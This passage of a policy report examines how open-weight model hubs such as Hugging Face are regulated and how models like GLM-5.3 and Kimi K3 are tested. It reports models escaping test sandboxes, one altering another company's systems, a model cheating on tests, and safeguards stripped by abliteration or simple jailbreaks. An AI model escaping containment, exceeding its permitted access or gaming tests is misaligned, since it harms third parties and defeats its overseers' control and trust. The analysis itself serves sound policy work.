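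The Act gives open releases two exemptions. It does not apply to AI systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under one of its bans or have to meet its transparency rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated pictures. Developers of open general-purpose models don't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must give regulators and customers, although they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. A developer who charges for the model loses these exemptions, but putting it on an open repository does not count as charging.

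The second exemption ends where a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must test them, including with hostile prompts, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. A model with 27 billion weights trained on 36 trillion tokens would need about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over half the threshold. It would have to train on about 62 trillion tokens to cross it. The Commission can designate a model below the line, so the threshold is not a guarantee of exemption, but a developer of a small and very capable model starts out without the duty to test it.

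Derivatives fall even further below the threshold. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said that, as a rule of thumb, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. That is about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations for the 27-billion-weight model. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁹, roughly 120,000 times too little, and abliteration by editing the weights takes far less still. A person who uploads an abliterated model therefore has none of a model provider's duties under this rule, even though removing the refusals may be the change that matters most for safety.

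The third role in the Act that might fit a hub is distributor, which means anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI system available on the EU market. Hugging Face is a business, and it does make systems available in the ordinary sense of the words. Gorwa and Veale, writing about the draft Act, accept that hubs might fit the definition but warn of a "head-on collision" with the rules that protect hosts. The final Act leaves the DSA's liability rules untouched, which favours the hubs. The dispute is of limited importance because a distributor's main duties are to check that a high-risk system, such as one for screening job applicants, carries the right mark and documents. Those duties would not oblige Hugging Face to find out what an abliterated model can do.

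Gorwa and Veale point to a less noticed source of power, the EU's general law on product safety checks. It requires online services to cooperate with the authorities that enforce product rules, including the AI Act. If a product poses a serious risk and nothing else would work, those authorities can order an online service to take down the content that offers it. A regulator can use this power on a hub without first deciding that the hub is a distributor, but only when a product rule covers the system.

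### The EU ban on undressing tools

The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirmed that one such rule took effect on 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or make child sexual abuse material. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), governments and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026.

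The final text is in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A provider breaks the ban in either of two situations:

- making such images is the system's intended purpose;
- such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make such material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so criminal law mainly covers cases such as a teenager who digitally undresses a classmate in a photograph. The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026,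 *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

A Space whose only function is to undress people clearly meets the first condition. The ordinary image editors in the AI Forensics audit come close to meeting the second, since most of the models tested undressed a person on a simple request. Their owners could still dispute what counts as adequate. The European Parliament and Council list possible safeguards in a recital, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on reports. They expect safeguards to match the state of the art and to prevent the outcome or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

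Neither the articles nor the recitals name hosts. Hugging Face does not offer its users' Spaces under its own name, so it is probably not their provider, and it does not itself use them to make such images. The recital's discussion of providers who keep control of a system "through a platform or a web interface" describes a company running its own service. The ban can still affect a hub indirectly. On the usual reading, an app that breaks the AI Act is illegal content under the DSA, so a hub that receives a clear enough notice has to act or risk liability. Someone complaining about a Space therefore no longer has to find a national law that forbids the tool itself.

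The law is much less clear about downloadable files. The ban applies to AI systems, and a LoRA file for an actress's face is not a system until somebody loads it into one. But the European Parliament and Council mention open-source releases when they discuss what a provider can reasonably do after people get round its safeguards, so they evidently did not mean to exclude open releases altogether. It is also unclear whether adding a LoRA file, which takes a few clicks in most image software, is a "significant technical modification". If it is, the developer of the base model is not responsible for the result. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover misuse of open-weight models and to give hosts duties of their own, which suggests that they do not think the current text goes far enough.

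The Commission may clarify some of this in its guidelines on the ban. It has published a draft and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

A short recital on child sexual abuse material may matter as much to analysts as the ban itself. Under it, the ban does not stop legitimate testing of a system for compliance where national law allows a "without right" defence, which covers people with a lawful reason to handle the material. That could let an authorised tester run a suspect image model and look at the output. But the defence depends on each country's criminal law, so a researcher in one member state may have a defence that a colleague in another lacks.

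The UK has addressed the problem through criminal law. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) is guidance for police on new offences of making or supplying undressing tools. A supply offence applies more naturally to a hub than rules about providers and deployers do, though a prosecutor would still have to show that the hub was the supplier.

### US law protects hosts and removes images

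Hubs have much stronger legal protection in the US than in the EU. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Since 1997, courts have applied this even where the service knew about the material and left it up, so a complaint that would end a host's protection in the EU generally has no such effect in the US. A hub can also remove any material in good faith without losing its protection. Section 230 does not block federal criminal charges or copyright claims.

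Storing an uploaded model fits this rule well, but running one fits less well because a picture generated in a Space did not exist until Hugging Face's computers made it. A victim could argue that the company helped create the picture rather than just passing on somebody else's information. The company could reply that the user supplied the request, the photograph and the model, and that it only rented out a machine.

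The Take It Down Act of 2025 is the main exception to the hands-off approach. It criminalises publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required certain platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal duty.

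The duty applies to services open to the public that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content. The Act lists messages, videos, images, games and audio files as examples. Models are not on the list, but the word "including" allows for other kinds of content, and users upload nearly everything on Hugging Face. Hugging Face probably falls under the Act, although it could argue that it is mainly a tool for developers.

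That would be of limited help, because the Act requires platforms to remove an "intimate visual depiction". A victim could demand that Hugging Face take down a sample picture on a model's page, but not the LoRA file used to make it, because a table of numbers is not a depiction. The UK's law on child abuse images avoids this gap because it also covers data that can be converted into an image. A victim would also have nothing to identify in her takedown request if an undressing Space showed no samples and deleted each result.

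### California's frontier law and the export controls

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, regulates developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and say how they tested a new model. All developers covered by the law must report serious safety incidents to the state. The law counts later fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ operations, but it does not require hubs to check uploads. An analyst could still use the published tests of a very large open-weight base model to learn something about its derivatives.

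The US government can restrict exports of sensitive technology, and in June 2026 it used this power on AI models. Egan, a former government legal adviser, called this use "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the US. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a critical commentary, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere.

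The order worked while it lasted because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. Nobody could have obeyed the same order for a model that people had already downloaded. US export rules also generally exclude technology that is already public, such as a model that anyone can download from a hub. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For a new American model, the obvious chokepoint is just before its developer uploads it. Export controls do little about a Chinese model such as GLM-5.3, which was never an American export.

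Requiring a licence to publish model weights would raise a constitutional problem in the US. Courts there have treated some computer code as speech under the First Amendment, and they are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing scheme include First Amendment protections regardless. A hub can remove a model under its own rules without raising this problem, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies.

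### Official responses to the July 2026 audit

Senator Hassan wrote to Delangue on 30 July 2026, two days after AI Forensics published its audit of Spaces. In the letter, which is on the Joint Economic Committee's website, she asked what review an image-editing Space had to pass before it went public, how Hugging Face made sure that Spaces followed its rules, and what extra safeguards it had against sexual images of minors. She also asked how many Spaces and other tools the company had found that could make intimate images without consent, and how many it had removed or otherwise acted against. Those two numbers would provide much of the information about enforcement that the company has not disclosed.

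Hassan also asked Hugging Face to explain its own role in preventing misuse and the roles of the Space's owner, the underlying model's developer and any outside service. How to divide this responsibility is a problem in all of these laws, and each party may be relying on one of the others. She further asked how victims can report a tool that somebody has used against them.

Hassan requested answers by 20 August. She signed as the committee's ranking member, its senior member from the minority party. Her letter was not a subpoena, so the company could give partial answers or none.

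Loupia (2026) reported on 30 July, in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, had referred the findings to the European Commission; Pharos, the police service that takes reports of illegal online content; and Arcom, the French regulator for broadcasting and online platforms. Involving all three made sense because each has different powers. Pharos can pursue individual illegal items and offenders. Arcom supervises platforms under the DSA, and would be the lead regulator for Hugging Face if the company's main EU establishment is in France, where it has long had an office. The Commission leads on very large platforms, which Hugging Face does not appear to be, but it also oversees general-purpose models through its AI Office.

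The only reported result is that the Commission is examining the findings, which doesn't commit it to opening a case. The ban on undressing tools did not yet apply when El Haïry made the referrals. Anyone who now finds a Space offering such a tool can complain under the AI Act. The AI Office handles the complaint only if the same company or group made both the app and the general-purpose model behind it, or if the app is part of a very large platform. Most Spaces are one person's app built around somebody else's model, so a national authority would usually handle the complaint.

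### Who can demand information, order removal or order a test

The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office new powers over the systems it supervises. It can demand documents, inspect offices, order a company to provide access to a system and explain it, appoint outside experts and impose fines. It could already run its own evaluations of general-purpose models and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. No American body in the table has a comparable power to test.

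| Who | Can demand information from | Can order removal of | Can order or run a test of |
|---|---|---|---|
| National DSA regulators, such as Arcom | Hubs they supervise | Nothing directly in most cases, but can order a hub to stop breaking the DSA | No specific power over models |
| European Commission under the DSA | Very large platforms | As above, for very large platforms | The platform's own systems |
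| AI Office | Developers of general-purpose models; makers of the apps it supervises | Models and apps, through their makers | General-purpose models and the apps it supervises |
| National AI Act authorities | Makers and professional users of AI systems | Banned or non-compliant systems; online listings if the risk is serious | AI systems |
| FTC | Platforms under the Take It Down Act | Intimate images, by enforcing the 48-hour duty | No specific power over models |
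| California | Developers of the largest models | Nothing | Nothing, though large developers must describe their own tests |
| US Commerce Department, through export controls | Exporters | Nothing already published | Nothing |
| A single senator | Anyone willing to answer | Nothing | Nothing |

The entries in the last column depend less on legal powers for an open-weight model than for a closed one. A regulator can download the weights like anybody else and test them without asking the developer or the hub. It needs legal powers mainly to obtain information the weights don't contain, such as the uploader's identity, the training data, earlier complaints and the number of downloads, and to make somebody act on the test results.

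Suppose the AI Office did this with the abliterated coding model and found that it could break into unpatched servers. It could question the developer of the base model and, if that model posed a systemic risk, require changes to future releases. The person who removed the refusals would not count as a model provider. If they had published the derivative under an open licence and none of the Act's bans covered it, the rules for AI systems would probably not apply either. The DSA would require Hugging Face to remove the derivative only if somebody could show that it broke another law. Otherwise the AI Office could send its results to Hugging Face and ask the company to apply its own content policy.

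## Who analyses open-weight models now, and what is assigned to no one

Most people who test open-weight models can only publish their results and ask somebody else to act on them. Between August and October 2026, at least six organisations examined GLM-5.3, the Chinese model on which several of the abliterated derivatives on Hugging Face are based. They were its developer Z.AI, the American and Japanese governments' AI institutes, Anthropic, Epoch AI and a security company called Irregular. As far as their published findings show, all six tested the developer's own release or a version they had altered themselves, and none reported on the derivatives that other people had uploaded.

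### Government institutes

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones at hacking. AISI, a government body, has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. For each open model, its staff looked for an earlier closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

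They used 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually require ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. They also used simulated company networks. The one they describe in most detail, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which they estimate would take a human expert around 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | On the short tasks | On "The Last Ones" |
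|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with a closed model 4 months older | Level with a closed model almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with a closed model 5 months older | Worse than a closed model 7 months older |

AISI sums this up as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The range fits GLM-5.2, but DeepSeek V4-Pro must have lagged by more than seven months on the simulated network. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

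The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* traces CAISI's study of DeepSeek to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which calls for federal evaluation of foreign AI systems. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It also tests for things that have little to do with a hub's safety rules, such as censorship. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. CAISI also counted the model's downloads from Hugging Face, which give a rough idea of how many people a problem in it could affect. In its first month, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had in the same period.

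Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) finished a 21-page assessment of it on 8 July. CAISI judged the model about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, the closed model AISI had matched it with on the short tasks. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI measured overall ability, while AISI measured hacking. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a lag of eight months, against AISI's five on short tasks. The gap between these figures may reflect the different measures, since a model can be further behind in general than it is at hacking.

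The institutes together tested a third Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot launched it as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the model on 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run the attacker's own code, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one run out of ten. This proves that the model can finish the attack but not how reliably, because one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

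CAISI also places models on a scale of hacking ability, where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher would solve it about 91% of the time. Kimi K3's position is uncertain because it is based on one benchmark, while the other models' scores are based on many more tasks.

The assessment of Kimi K3 took a week, but other results have taken much longer to appear. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. The official wants tougher policies on Chinese AI and may be impatient for that reason. Still, the account is first-hand, and it suggests that testing was not the main cause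 of the delay.

Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own study of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. It found the model more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Governments fund all three institutes. No hub has to act when one of them publishes a worrying result.

### Developers and their competitors

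A model's developer is the only analyst who can always act on a result before the public has the weights. Z.AI did so to some extent with GLM-5.3. On 14 August it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

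GLM-5.3's safeguards were still weak after the delay. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study by Anthropic staff, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them with simple techniques 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own Claude models with their safeguards on. In April, Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because the model could build complete exploits without human help. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 could also do this, though it succeeded in only 12% of its attempts on known browser flaws. They think the weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, but acknowledge that defenders can use the same abilities.

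Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, because it sells access to closed models and a capable free model could take its customers. A finding that GLM-5.3 is dangerous also supports Anthropic's cautious release of Mythos Preview. The comparison with Claude fairly describes what an attacker would face, but no open-weight model could pass the same test for long, because users can remove the safeguards.

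Evidence from two organisations that don't sell competing models supports what the study found about the model's abilities. Twelve days earlier, CAISI had ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking, and Epoch AI later used it to build working exploits for Firefox. Anthropic's commercial interest matters more when the argument moves from the model's abilities to the harm they could cause, because that step depends on judgement. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, notes that Epoch AI's exploit worked only if a Firefox user visited a website the attacker had prepared, so finding the flaw was one of several stages. A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have coped with an open release of Mythos Preview. After a run of serious security disclosures in October, he largely stood by this but wrote that he was nervous about it.

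Companies also choose which studies to do and publish, and Anthropic has little commercial reason to publish one showing that a competitor's model is harmless. Anyone who counted such studies without accounting for this selection would overestimate how harmful the models are.

### Security companies, non-profits, academics and journalists

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model also broke instructions in separate tests. A model that finds the answer by a forbidden route can look more skilled than it is, so analysts can't rely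 on scores alone, and somebody has to read the records of what the model did.

Two other security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, had tested GLM-5.2 in June and found it level with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry's researchers also said Z.AI might have trained it illegally on the outputs of two American models. Z.AI did not respond to that suggestion. Companies like these gain publicity from testing a famous new model within days of its release, but would gain little from testing an obscure derivative.

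The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of hacking and biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because that model refused so often, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Outsiders can therefore sometimes learn more about an open-weight model than about a closed one, and the open-weight model's developer can't block their accounts.

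Some non-profit work is closer to demonstration than measurement. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its refusals removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, which shows that it would respond to such a request but not that its instructions would work. MacCarthy does not say whether anyone checked them.

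The Oxford researchers and Transformer's reporters had few resources for testing dangerous abilities, but they examined ordinary uploads, which the government institutes' published reports do not cover.

| Analyst | Usual subject | What prompts a test | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Dangerous abilities of leading models | A release that may be the best of its kind | UK government |
| CAISI | Abilities, safeguards and censorship | A major release; US policy on foreign AI | US government |
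| Original developer | Its own model | A planned release | The developer |
| Rival developer | A competitor's strongest model | Abilities close to its own models' | The rival |
| Security company | Hacking ability | A newsworthy release or a client's request | The company or its client |
| Non-profit | Refusals, modified models, undressing apps | Its own priorities | Mostly donors |
| Academics | Model cards, deepfake models, test methods | A research question | Universities and research funders |
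| Journalists | Models that appear to break a hub's rules | Tips and their own searches | Their outlets |

A hub in the EU may have to act on a result from any of these groups if it makes clear that a particular model is illegal, but the hub can ignore results that show only that a model is dangerous.

### The American plan to monitor open models

The US government once had an outline for doing this work regularly. In July 2024 NTIA, which had found marginal risk hard to quantify, advised the government to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them at that time. Officials would collect evidence, partly through research and audits, and compare it with indicators set for particular risks. If a risk grew serious enough, they could restrict access to some models or respond in another way. NTIA also wanted the government to keep enough technical, legal and social-science staff to interpret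 the evidence.

The recommendation had no budget of its own. NTIA wrote it to fulfil President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. CAISI now does some of what NTIA recommended, and the lag AISI measures would make a good indicator. But no American agency appears to have published risk thresholds for open-weight models or a schedule for testing them. The former official in Just Security calls the government's testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic".

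In 2026 the Trump administration started a voluntary safety review of advanced models, but it has published very little about it. MacCarthy writes that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, whether Chinese or American. He attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. They were mainly trying to prevent export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, and in his view they got more than they needed.

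MacCarthy's example is Meta, which kept one version of its Muse Spark model closed and planned to release the weights of the next. During security testing, the closed version got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. It would be odd to review that version but exempt its successor because its weights are open. MacCarthy is arguing for a policy change and relies on limited public information, so the details of the exclusion remain uncertain. The exclusion evidently did not stop CAISI from testing GLM-5.3 in September. An American open-weight model may get less government scrutiny than a Chinese one, since the action plan directs attention to foreign systems and the review leaves out open-weight models.

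### Legal permission to run a test

Somebody who tests a coding model on her own machines usually breaks no law, as long as the model stays there. Meta's model escaped because Irregular, which was running the test, made a mistake. MacCarthy reports that Kimi K3 also escaped from a test, though it didn't break into anyone else's site. Hacking offences generally require knowledge or intent, so an accidental escape may not be a crime, but the tester could still face a claim for damages. A university would reasonably want good isolation and insurance before it let a student run such a test.

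Models that may generate sexual images of children are much harder to test lawfully. UK law treats generating such an image as making one. Having a legitimate reason is a defence to possessing an image, but the exception for making one is narrower and mainly covers criminal investigations and court cases. It does not cover a researcher testing whether a model is safe.

The Crime and Policing Bill, which the UK government introduced in February 2025, also targeted the generators. It proposed a maximum sentence of five years for making, possessing or supplying anything made or adapted to create these images. The definition included electronic data, so a LoRA file could qualify, and an analyst might be at risk as soon as she downloaded one, even if she only wanted to inspect its weights. An ordinary image model would not qualify merely because someone could misuse it.

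In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models for this ability. It said the tests could also check for protections against extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The amendment would remove the main legal obstacle for the groups that ministers choose. The government did not name academics or journalists, and it is unclear whether a hub would count as a developer. The proposal would also permit testing without requiring anyone to do it, so an authorised charity that examined one suspicious model would have no duty to examine the next.

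In the EU, a tester's defence depends on national law, so a team with members in several countries might have to do the sensitive part of its work in one of those countries.

### The argument that there is an institutional gap

People who think that this arrangement leaves important work undone can put their case in four premises:

1. Some decisions about hosted models require scientific analysis.
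2. Hubs lack the capacity to do it.
3. Regulators lack the mandate or the staff.
4. Outside researchers lack funding, legal protection and standing, meaning a right to make somebody consider their findings.

They conclude that nobody can be relied on to do the analysis, even when a model is dangerous enough to need it.

Scientific analysis is needed, but it is easy to exaggerate how much. For example, Hugging Face's staff could have recognised most of the sexual deepfake tools from their names and descriptions.

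Six organisations have already tested the base GLM-5.3 model, so even an abliterated version with a neutral model card needs less new research than it first appears. Unless the uploader also merged it or trained it further, the missing work is mostly linking the upload to those results and deciding what they justify.

A small site run by volunteers lacks the capacity to hire a team of security researchers, but Hugging Face could afford a serious team if its owners wanted one. Suppose the 30 analysts from the earlier estimate of a year's screening work each cost $300,000 a year, including computing. The total would be $9 million, less than 1% of the up to $1 billion for retaining employees in the Nvidia deal. The number of analysts is only an illustration, and the company would need different specialists for biology and hacking. Hugging Face already employs people who research these problems,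 but it has no published rule on dangerous abilities for such a team to apply.

The public bodies involved have narrow mandates. NIST can issue guidelines for testing models but can't make anyone follow them. AISI is a research body and not a regulator. The EU's AI Office has real powers over the developers of general-purpose models, but these usually don't cover someone who only removes a model's refusals.

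Staffing is a smaller problem for regulators, at least for the most prominent models. AISI and CAISI produced preliminary results on Kimi K3 in only a week. The former official in Just Security describes CAISI as underfunded and estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a strong operation, including regular evaluations of Chinese models. That would not cover testing millions of uploads, but a government institute does not need to test them all. It could test the strongest base models in their worst-case form and publish the results for hubs to use.

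Researchers' shortage of money is partly a shortage of people and good tests. AISI estimated that one run of "The Last Ones" with GLM-5.2 cost $46 for 100 million tokens, so ten runs would cost $460. The short tasks could use at most

70 tasks × 5 attempts × 2.5 million tokens = 875 million tokens,

which would cost about $400 at the same rate. A non-profit could repeat both parts for less than $1,000 in model use, although prices vary between providers. But it would first need the tasks and the simulated network, which took experts much longer to build, and somebody who could tell skill from cheating. A derivative that no company offers online would add the cost of renting hardware to run it.

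How much legal protection researchers need depends heavily on the subject, and they need it most for work on child abuse images. For hacking and most biology questions, they can usually test an open-weight model without asking its developer. Whatever the subject, they have no standing to demand a response to what they find. Hugging Face acted on only some of the models that Transformer's reporters had sent it, and a laboratory with a much more technical finding would have no stronger claim.

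Several institutions can analyse leading base models, and some do it well. None is responsible for applying the results to derivatives hosted on a hub, or for deciding what happens to a derivative that is legal but dangerous.

### Should the developer or the user answer for the harm?

Some people object that hubs should not be responsible for analysing models. They argue that the developer chose what to train, knows the most about the model and can test it before release. In their view, the person who runs the model chooses what to do with it, and the hub only passes the file along. MacCarthy accepts the point about developers, and wants the law to make them reduce the risks of their models to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights.

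This would be an improvement, since most developers of open-weight models now follow none of the testing approaches that RAND proposes. Government payments could also help. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the US government promise to pay American developers who deliver open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Somebody would have to test those models before the government paid, so the scheme would create a reason, and presumably a budget, for analysis.

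Neither idea deals with the anonymous person who downloads a safe release and makes it dangerous. That person will not apply for the payment, and may be hard to find or live abroad. Holding users responsible has a similar weakness. A criminal who runs a model at home to carry out an attack is to blame for it, but has no reason to assess the model for anyone else's benefit.

Companies that run models for customers have more to lose, but they can also leave the customers to check the models. In documentation quoted by Just Security, Microsoft warns that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves the customer to assess their safety. That customer may be a small business that assumed someone had already done so.

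The party to blame for a model can also differ from the party that analyses it. Even if a court held an uploader entirely responsible for a model, the hub would still have to decide whether to keep distributing it after a credible warning. MacCarthy's own proposal relies on hubs for this reason. He wants the government to ban open-weight models that fail a safety assessment, and expects the ban to work partly because it can apply to platforms such as Hugging Face.

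### Hugging Face under Nvidia

If Hugging Face took on more of the analysis, the interests of its owner, Nvidia, would matter. Nvidia sells chips for running open-weight models, so it gains when such models are popular. In his announcement of the purchase, Huang mentioned that he had recently co-written an open letter on the importance of open weights to the AI economy, and he argued that open models strengthen cybersecurity. These views suit his business, though they may be sincere and even correct.

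Removing one abliterated model would not noticeably affect Nvidia's sales, but a public rule that some open-weight models are too capable to host might reduce them, because governments could copy the rule and customers might hesitate to build on open models. Nvidia therefore has more reason to resist a general standard than to protect any particular upload. It would face a more direct conflict of interest if someone complained about one of its own models, or about a model from a company that makes rival chips.

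The purchase may also bring some benefit, because Nvidia can afford a better safety team and, given its size, has more to fear from regulators and lawsuits than an independent start-up. Nobody can yet know which influence will be stronger. Hugging Face's uneven enforcement began years before Nvidia agreed to buy it, and Hugging Face already had its own commercial reason to keep popular models online.

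## Whether acting at a hub reduces harm

Analysing a model is worthwhile only if somebody can use the result to prevent harm. A hub's strongest response is to remove the model, and people disagree about how much harm that prevents.

The argument for removal is that hubs make models easy to find and use by offering search, fast downloads and ready-to-run apps in one place. Someone who can't get a model there has to find another source, trust that the file is genuine and perhaps set up the software alone, and some people will give up. In comments to NTIA in 2024, Hugging Face wrote that a platform can remove models that break its rules, "drastically reducing availability".

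The argument against removal is that copies survive and people go and find them. How much a removal achieves therefore depends on the next-best source:

added effort = effort through the easiest remaining source − effort through the hub.

Removing a model makes misuse almost no harder if twenty equivalent models stay on the site, but removing the only convenient copy may make it much harder, at least for people without much skill or patience.

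### LLaMA and Shoggoth

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights on 4chan as a BitTorrent download. BitTorrent splits files into pieces that users send directly to one another, so there is no central copy for a company to delete. Meta later sent GitHub a takedown notice over a script that fetched the weights, but the torrent kept circulating. Within weeks, programmers were running the smaller versions on laptops.

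The LLaMA leak showed that gating fails as soon as one person with access shares the file. It is weaker evidence about the effect of removing ordinary uploads, because a torrent works only while people keep sharing it. Plenty of people were willing to do that for LLaMA, which was probably the most wanted set of weights at the time. Hugging Face also told NTIA that torrents are hard to update and that downloaders have to trust whoever shares them. Some developers use them anyway, as xAI did in 2024 to release its Grok model.

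Shoggoth, the peer-to-peer hub that Gorwa and Veale listed in 2023, took the same idea further. Its makers wanted to prevent censorship of software, so they had users' computers store and pass on the models. Removal would be nearly pointless if most people used a hub like that, but there is little sign that they do. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) traced the sexual image models that users of one 4chan board were sharing and found that 98.7% came through a single public website. A website can lose its domain or its hosting company, but users evidently accept that risk because the site is convenient.

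### Civitai's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

In May 2025 Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment processors. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 404 Media expected the ban to hamper the making of non-consensual pornography "at least temporarily". Tensor.Art, a similar site, soon restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, the makers of such models were running out of easy places to host them.

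Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. Its users had already started organising on Discord, a chat service, to save them, and some shared a program that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models there, under names such as "LORA" or "Test model". Searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would not have turned them up, so visitors used the archivists' own search tool.

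About a tenth of the models known to have been deleted had therefore reappeared on Hugging Face within roughly two months. This is a minimum, because the reporter could find only copies that the archivists had listed. The rest may be gone, or they may still be on private drives or on sites that nobody checked.

The copying was still going on a year later. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, collected almost 24,000 image models from eight sites, up to the end of May 2026. They counted any model advertised for something that at least one large hub prohibits or restricts, so the total includes many models of copyrighted cartoon characters and only 935 of real people. One of the eight sites, CivArchive, publishes no content policy and indexes files stored elsewhere. It still offered 997 models that Civitai had removed.

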